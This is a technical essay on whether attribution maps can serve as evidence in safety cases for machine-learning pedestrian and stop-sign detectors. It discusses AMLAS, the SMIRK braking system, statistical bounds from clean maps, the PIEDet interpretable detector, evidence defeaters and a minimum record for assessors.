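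AMLAS, a method from the University of York, gives more detail on machine learning. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the safety case to deploying the model, and each adds to the argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, expect a minimum of "requirements on both the performance and robustness of the ML model". This minimum doesn't include explanations of individual outputs.

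Paterson and colleagues use a stop sign detector as their worked example. It must find any stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a false one in less than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They turn these requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which must hold across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

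Nothing in that list varies the sign's surroundings. A detector that recognised signs only when a junction was visible could meet every requirement if all the test signs stood at junctions. If attribution maps highlighted the junction, an engineer could add "junction visible or not" to the list and collect images of signs with and without one. AMLAS lets a team revise its requirements and data in this way when it finds problems late in development.

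The example also suggests why a safety case should include a separate claim about shortcuts. Paterson and colleagues point out that the car sees each sign in many frames, which gives it several chances to recognise the sign. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the detector would miss five in a row about once in 3.2 million times. But if the detector needs to see a junction to recognise the sign and there isn't one, it may well miss the sign in all five frames.

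A team might also cite documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, UL 4600 on safety cases for autonomous products, and machine learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator. A safety case that cites any of these in support of maps should quote the clause and the edition, because a general call for explainability doesn't specify how often an explanation may be wrong.

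### A published safety case without maps

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues published it with a complete AMLAS safety case of 34 items, which they believe is the first fully open one for a machine learning component in driver assistance. The safety case doesn't use attribution maps. They write that SMIRK's models "do not actively explain their outputs" and refer readers to a review of methods that could. They value interpretability mainly in the safety argument itself. For instance, they chose a simple overlap measure partly so that an assessor could follow the results.

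The evidence comes from inspections of the requirements and data, tests on about 209,000 images that the developers had not used, and simulated drives. In the 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in all but two, where the pedestrian started 15 or 20 metres from the car.

Leaving out maps seems reasonable for SMIRK. Every scene shows a similar rural road in clear daylight, with no traffic and at most one pedestrian. If the detector used the road surface as a cue, the cue would be present everywhere the system is meant to work, so it wouldn't be a shortcut. It could become one if developers extended the system to other kinds of road, which Borg and colleagues suggest as future research. Maps could then help developers choose the new tests.

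Testing revealed something like a shortcut in the project's detector. The developers found that it couldn't tell pedestrians from simple shapes unless the training images included some cylinders. Without them, it could apparently do well by finding anything that stood out from the road. A map would probably have highlighted the object whether or not the detector used this shortcut, so a low context score would have been falsely reassuring.

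Even with the cylinders, the detector gave false alarms within 80 metres in 0.21% of the verification images, about twice the limit of 0.1%. Roughly half of these false alarms were on pyramids. The developers added a second network that rejects detections unlike the training data, which reduced the rate to 0.015%. It also rejected some real pedestrians, so the miss rate within 50 metres rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the 7% limit.

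This filter offers little protection against a shortcut in the surroundings. It runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian, so it can't recover one that the detector missed. It also examines only the contents of the box, so a pedestrian in front of an unfamiliar background could pass without a warning. The developers first gave it the whole image, but the object then had too little effect on the result.

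The filter also makes investigating a failure harder. Once it rejects an object, SMIRK treats that object as an anomaly in every later frame. If the car then failed to brake, a map for one of those frames might show a valid detection based on the head and legs. Investigators have to find out which component failed before they ask what the detector relied on.

### What 300 clean maps can show

Suppose a team selects 300 independent pedestrian detections at random, and none of their maps exceeds the limit for attribution outside the person. Let r be the share of detections that rely on their surroundings, meaning that they would disappear if the surroundings changed. Let h be the hit rate, the chance that a map reveals such reliance when it exists. The chance of seeing no warning in n maps is:

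P(no warning) = (1 − rh)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%:

r = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / h

For 300 detections, the top of the fraction is 0.0099. The table gives the bound for different hit rates.

| Hit rate of the maps | Upper bound on the share of detections that rely on their surroundings |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 40%, known exactly | 2.5% |
| 40%, estimated from 80 hits in 200 trials | 3.7% |
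| 40%, estimated from 8 hits in 20 trials | 6.4% |
| Unknown | No bound |

The two estimated rows allow for uncertainty in both the sample and the hit rate. To keep 95% confidence overall, the team can use a 97.5% bound for each. With 8 hits in 20, the true hit rate could be as low as 19%. Dividing the sample's upper bound of 1.22% by 0.19 gives about 6.4%.

If the hit rate h is unknown, the maps give no bound, because h could be zero. For example, if every detection relied on a logo in the far corner of the frame, 300 G-CAME maps could all look clean, and so could 3,000, because G-CAME fades out distant regions. If the hit rate is known, a larger sample lowers the bound. At a hit rate of 40%, about 750 clean maps would bring it down to 1%.

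The team can estimate the hit rate by planting shortcuts. It takes detections that disappear when the planted cue is removed, makes a map for each, and counts how many maps exceed the limit. These detections should come from several separately trained copies of the detector, since maps from one copy may all succeed or fail together. The hit rate from a blinded review can't be used here, because it measures how often reviewers find the cue after seeing a whole batch of maps.

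Each kind of cue needs its own bound. If the maps always reveal a bright mark but reveal a blurred background only 20% of the time, the bounds are 1% for marks and 5% for blur, before allowing for uncertainty in the hit rates. Applying these bounds to real cues, such as kerbs, assumes that they are as easy to reveal as the planted ones. The safety case should state this assumption, because it is probably too optimistic.

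The calculation also depends on the 300 detections being independent. If they are 30 frames from each of ten drives, and frames from the same drive always give the same result, the team has only ten independent observations. The bound is then 26% even with perfect maps.

A single warning among the 300 detections weakens the evidence but doesn't ruin it. If the warning is genuine, the bound rises from 2.5% to 3.9% at a known hit rate of 40%. The team should use an edited image to check whether the warning is genuine, and shouldn't drop the detection from the sample just because the map looked odd.

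These differences can decide whether a detector meets its requirement. Suppose a detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians and misses 3.2% in tests, the same figures as SMIRK within 50 metres. It then moves to roads without the familiar surroundings but otherwise performs equally well. With a bound of 2.5%, it could miss up to 5.6% of pedestrians in total, which is within the limit, but with a bound of 6.4% it could miss up to 9.4%, which is over it. The clean maps are the same in both cases, and the bounds differ only because of what is known about the maps' hit rate.

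Editing images supports the claim more directly. If the team replaces the kerb, pavement and parked cars together in 300 independent images and loses no detections, the same formula gives a bound of about 1% for reliance on those cues. This calculation doesn't need a hit rate for maps, but the edits have to be realistic and complete. Maps can still help the team choose what to edit, and they may reveal a cue that the edits left in place. Where both kinds of evidence cover the same cue, the safety case should rely mainly on the edits.

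### Explaining a detector or building an interpretable one

Some researchers see a larger role for maps. Florez-Zela argues that a box does not show the image evidence behind it, which is "precisely the kind of information a safety case requires". Andres and colleagues present maps as a remedy for the lack of trust that keeps detectors out of workplaces where a mistake could injure someone, such as a space that people share with a robot arm.

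Florez-Zela is right that accuracy scores leave this gap. The argument from trust is weaker, because a convincing map may make an operator more comfortable without making the detector less likely to miss a person. If the map is wrong, the added trust is a hazard.

Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefer models that are interpretable by design, at least for high-stakes decisions. A map made after a detection comes from a separate calculation, so it can be wrong about the model. Xiang, Dai and colleagues raise the same objection in *PIEDet* (2026) and offer a one-stage detector that produces its own maps. The detector builds on prototypes, an approach that Rudin and others applied to image classifiers in 2019.

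A prototype is a learned list of numbers that represents the typical features of a class. At each grid location, PIEDet compares the network's features z with the prototype p for "person" and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1:

S(i, j) = σ( z(i, j) · p + b )

PIEDet classifies objects with these scores and also displays them as a map. It produces a set of scores at each of three grid sizes. To make the map, it enlarges the three sets to the size of the image, averages them, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The map therefore comes directly from the classification step and needs no masks or gradients.

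This more interpretable design didn't reduce accuracy, at least in these tests. On ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC, PIEDet reached an mAP of 66.3%, against 62.3% for YOLOv8, and on photographs taken in poor light it scored 69.1% against 64.4%. It was also slightly faster.

However, only the last step of the classification is easy to interpret. An ordinary deep network computes the features z, and each location's features can depend on pixels well outside the object. Suppose the person's pixels contribute 1.5 to the match at the pedestrian's location, a nearby kerb contributes 1.0, and b is −1. The score is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and without the kerb it falls to σ(0.5) = 0.62. If this location has the strongest response in the image, the map peaks on the pedestrian with or without the kerb. Rescaling gives the two peaks the same brightness, so the maps show neither the drop in score nor its cause.

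PIEDet also makes one map per class, so 20 pedestrians share a map. A separate branch of the network computes the boxes. The University of York's *Interpretability techniques* calls a model intrinsically transparent only if people can understand the whole model, not just some of its decisions. With 10.8 million parameters, PIEDet hardly meets that standard.

PIEDet's maps weren't consistently more faithful than post hoc maps. Xiang and colleagues compared them with ODAM maps on three datasets, using the detector's class confidence as the response. ODAM had the better deletion score on all three, for example 0.357 against 0.379 in poor light (lower is better). PIEDet had the better insertion score on two. These tests used one PIEDet map for all the well-detected objects of a class, which may have put PIEDet at a disadvantage. They don't measure whether PIEDet relies on an object's surroundings.

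A detector that is interpretable by design needs the same tests for shortcuts as any other detector. PIEDet produces a map that takes little compute and has a known link to the class score. The map is useful for finding hazards, but it is not enough to support a claim that the detector ignores kerbs.

### What would defeat the evidence

In safety engineering, a defeater is a fact that would remove a piece of evidence's support for a claim. The most basic defeater for an attribution map is that its method hasn't been tested. If nobody has run the weight test on this detector and these images, the maps may show only edges in the photographs. Maps that look plausible still need testing. In an example from Poolpol and colleagues, all the maps meant to explain a cancer diagnosis highlighted the tumour, but across the test scans, some of the methods had deletion scores much closer to that of a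 random order than others did.

The choice of test can also favour a particular method. In the same study, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied when deletion continued to the end, but Rollout was ahead over the first 30%. A supplier who chose the stopping point after seeing the results could present the two methods as equal or Rollout as better.

Evidence from another driving domain is also weak. Because of the differences between PIE and JAAD, Florez-Zela recommends validating maps separately for each domain before using them in a safety case. A hit rate measured on sunny city streets may not hold on a motorway at night. Florez-Zela also warns against treating differences in deletion scores as safety margins.

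Tidy maps lose much of their value as evidence if training rewarded the detector for producing them. Odam-Train and PIEDet both do this. One of PIEDet's training penalties pushes the response for a class towards 1 inside the hand-drawn boxes and towards 0 outside them. The penalty doesn't always produce tidy maps, since on real photographs of haze only 18% of the map's total lay inside the objects. But when such a map stays on the pedestrian, the training is an obvious alternative explanation. An assessor should ask whether any part of the training used maps or object regions in this way, and rely on edited images if it did.

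Small changes to the input can also alter a map. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies in which changes too slight for people to notice affected saliency maps. The engineer can check for ordinary instability by remaking some maps after adding slight camera noise or compressing the image again. If the detection stays the same but the highlighted area moves from the kerb to the person, neither map is good evidence. One safeguard against deliberate tampering is to have the assessor choose the images and make the maps. Borg and colleagues note that ISO 21448 excludes attacks, so a safety case based only on that standard wouldn't cover tampering.

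Finally, selected examples can't support a claim about how often something happens. Ten clean maps from a supplier's presentation may not be typical of the thousands the supplier could have shown. SMIRK's verification is a good model because engineers from a company that had not developed the detector tested it on images kept separate from the training data. A team can do the same with maps by having someone outside the development group draw the sample.

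### The minimum record for an assessor

An assessor who receives maps as part of a safety case should ask for at least the following.

1. Method and settings. The record identifies the exact detector weights, the output list and the target of each map. It gives the layer or the masks, the fill value, any smoothing, the object region and the limit for attribution outside it. A retrained detector needs a new record.
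2. Randomisation result. This covers the same method, classes and kind of image as the evidence, with separate results for the class and the box. It includes the pass rule and the date when the team set it.
3. Planted-shortcut hit rate. The team reports hits and trials for each kind of cue, a confidence interval, and how often maps from clean copies raised a false alarm. It also shows that the faulty copies really relied on their cues.
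4. Intervention results. For each edit and its control, the record gives the number of independent images, the change in score and the detections lost. It includes cues that looked harmless in the maps, because a test of only the bright ones can't show what the maps missed.
5. Sampling plan. This states which roads, cameras, weather and confidence levels the sample represents, how many separate scenes it contains, who drew it and what they excluded. The team fixes the plan before making the maps and keeps every map, including those for missed pedestrians.

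If the randomisation result or the hit rate is missing, the assessor can still accept the maps as the reason for choosing certain edits, but should not count them as evidence that the detector ignores its surroundings.
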